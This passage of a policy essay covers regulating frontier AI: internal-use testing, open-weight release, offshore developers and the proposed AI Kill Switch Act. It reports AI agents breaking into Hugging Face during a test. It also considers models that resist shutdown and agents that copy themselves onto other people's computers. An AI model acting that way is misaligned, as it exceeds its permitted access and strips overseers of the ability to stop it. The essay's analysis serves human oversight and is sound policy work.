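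An unwritten promise is hard to check, because each side can later remember it differently. None of these reported agreements covered when a company may release a model, so they left that decision with each country.

### Use inside the company

A rule that applies only at release does not cover what a company does with a model beforehand. A company may use an unreleased model for months to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. If the model is dangerous, its access to the company's own systems may pose a greater risk than its access to customers.

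The best proposed remedy is the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Evaluators from outside the company would be an improvement on the voluntary arrangement that Anthropic and OpenAI have offered. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, could also require companies to limit how fast a model's abilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

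Requiring more tests before internal use may not be enough, because testing can itself be dangerous. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so such a rule would have applied too late to prevent this unless it also covered the test environment. It is also hard to say when internal use begins. An engineer who asks a half-trained model to fix a bug is using it, but few companies could work if each such request needed an inspector's approval.

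More modest proposals would keep the government informed. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI wants mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate serious incidents and more visibility into internal use. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill promoted by Rep. Whitesides's office, would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can develop their successors. Neither measure would stop a company, but officials need to know when there is an emergency to use emergency powers well.

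### Models that nobody can recall

With an open-weight model, the decision has to come before the developer publishes the weights. A developer could first offer the model only through its own servers, let outsiders test it there, and publish the weights if the results were good. Until it published the weights, the developer could still withdraw the model.

Requiring a license to release a model's weights could be unconstitutional in the United States. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but that any licensing scheme should include free-speech protections anyway. In 1965, the Supreme Court set out such protections for film censorship, requiring censors to decide quickly, go to court to justify a ban, and prove that the film was unprotected. A similar rule for weights would put the burden of proof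 on the government, whereas advocates of strict containment want it on the developer.

Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, sees only a narrow legal path for federal rules on open-weight models. Khawam thinks export controls can still help if the government applies them at the right points in the supply chain. But they would do little about weights that a developer in another country has already published.

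### Developers who move abroad

If one country refuses a release, a company can try another. The usual remedy is to apply the rule to every company that sells in the country, wherever it is based. The EU's AI Act already does this for developers that offer their models in the EU. If the MONITOR Act followed the same principle, a developer that left America to avoid the law would still need approval to sell there, and few AI companies could afford to give up American customers.

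This protects customers much better than it protects everyone else. A model running abroad can attack a computer in Ohio even if nobody in Ohio can buy it. The remedy is also weak against a developer that doesn't need the market, such as a military laboratory or a company with enough customers at home.

Controls on advanced chips, like those Anthony Aguirre proposes, would reach some of these developers, but only if the countries where the chipmakers and their suppliers operate cooperate. RANE also warns that American limits on releases and exports could shift foreign sales to Chinese rivals, and more of the world would then use models that the US government can't inspect.

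### Orders to shut down

A power to stop a model works only if someone has built a way to stop it. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Lieu's office. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) adds that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has said he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

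The option to slow a model is valuable because officials will hesitate to use a switch that can only turn everything off. In the June withdrawal, for example, the Commerce Department restricted access by foreigners, but Anthropic could not separate them from other users, so American customers lost access too. If a hospital or a power company had relied on one of the models, the order could itself have caused harm.

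The episode also shows that a cooperative developer can shut down a hosted model, but it is weak evidence that a developer could shut down a model that is trying to stay on. A shutdown order would not reach copies that agents had placed on other people's computers. Regular shutdown drills would reveal some of these problems in advance, including which customers can't cope without the model, but they would not help if the people monitoring the model failed to recognise an emergency.
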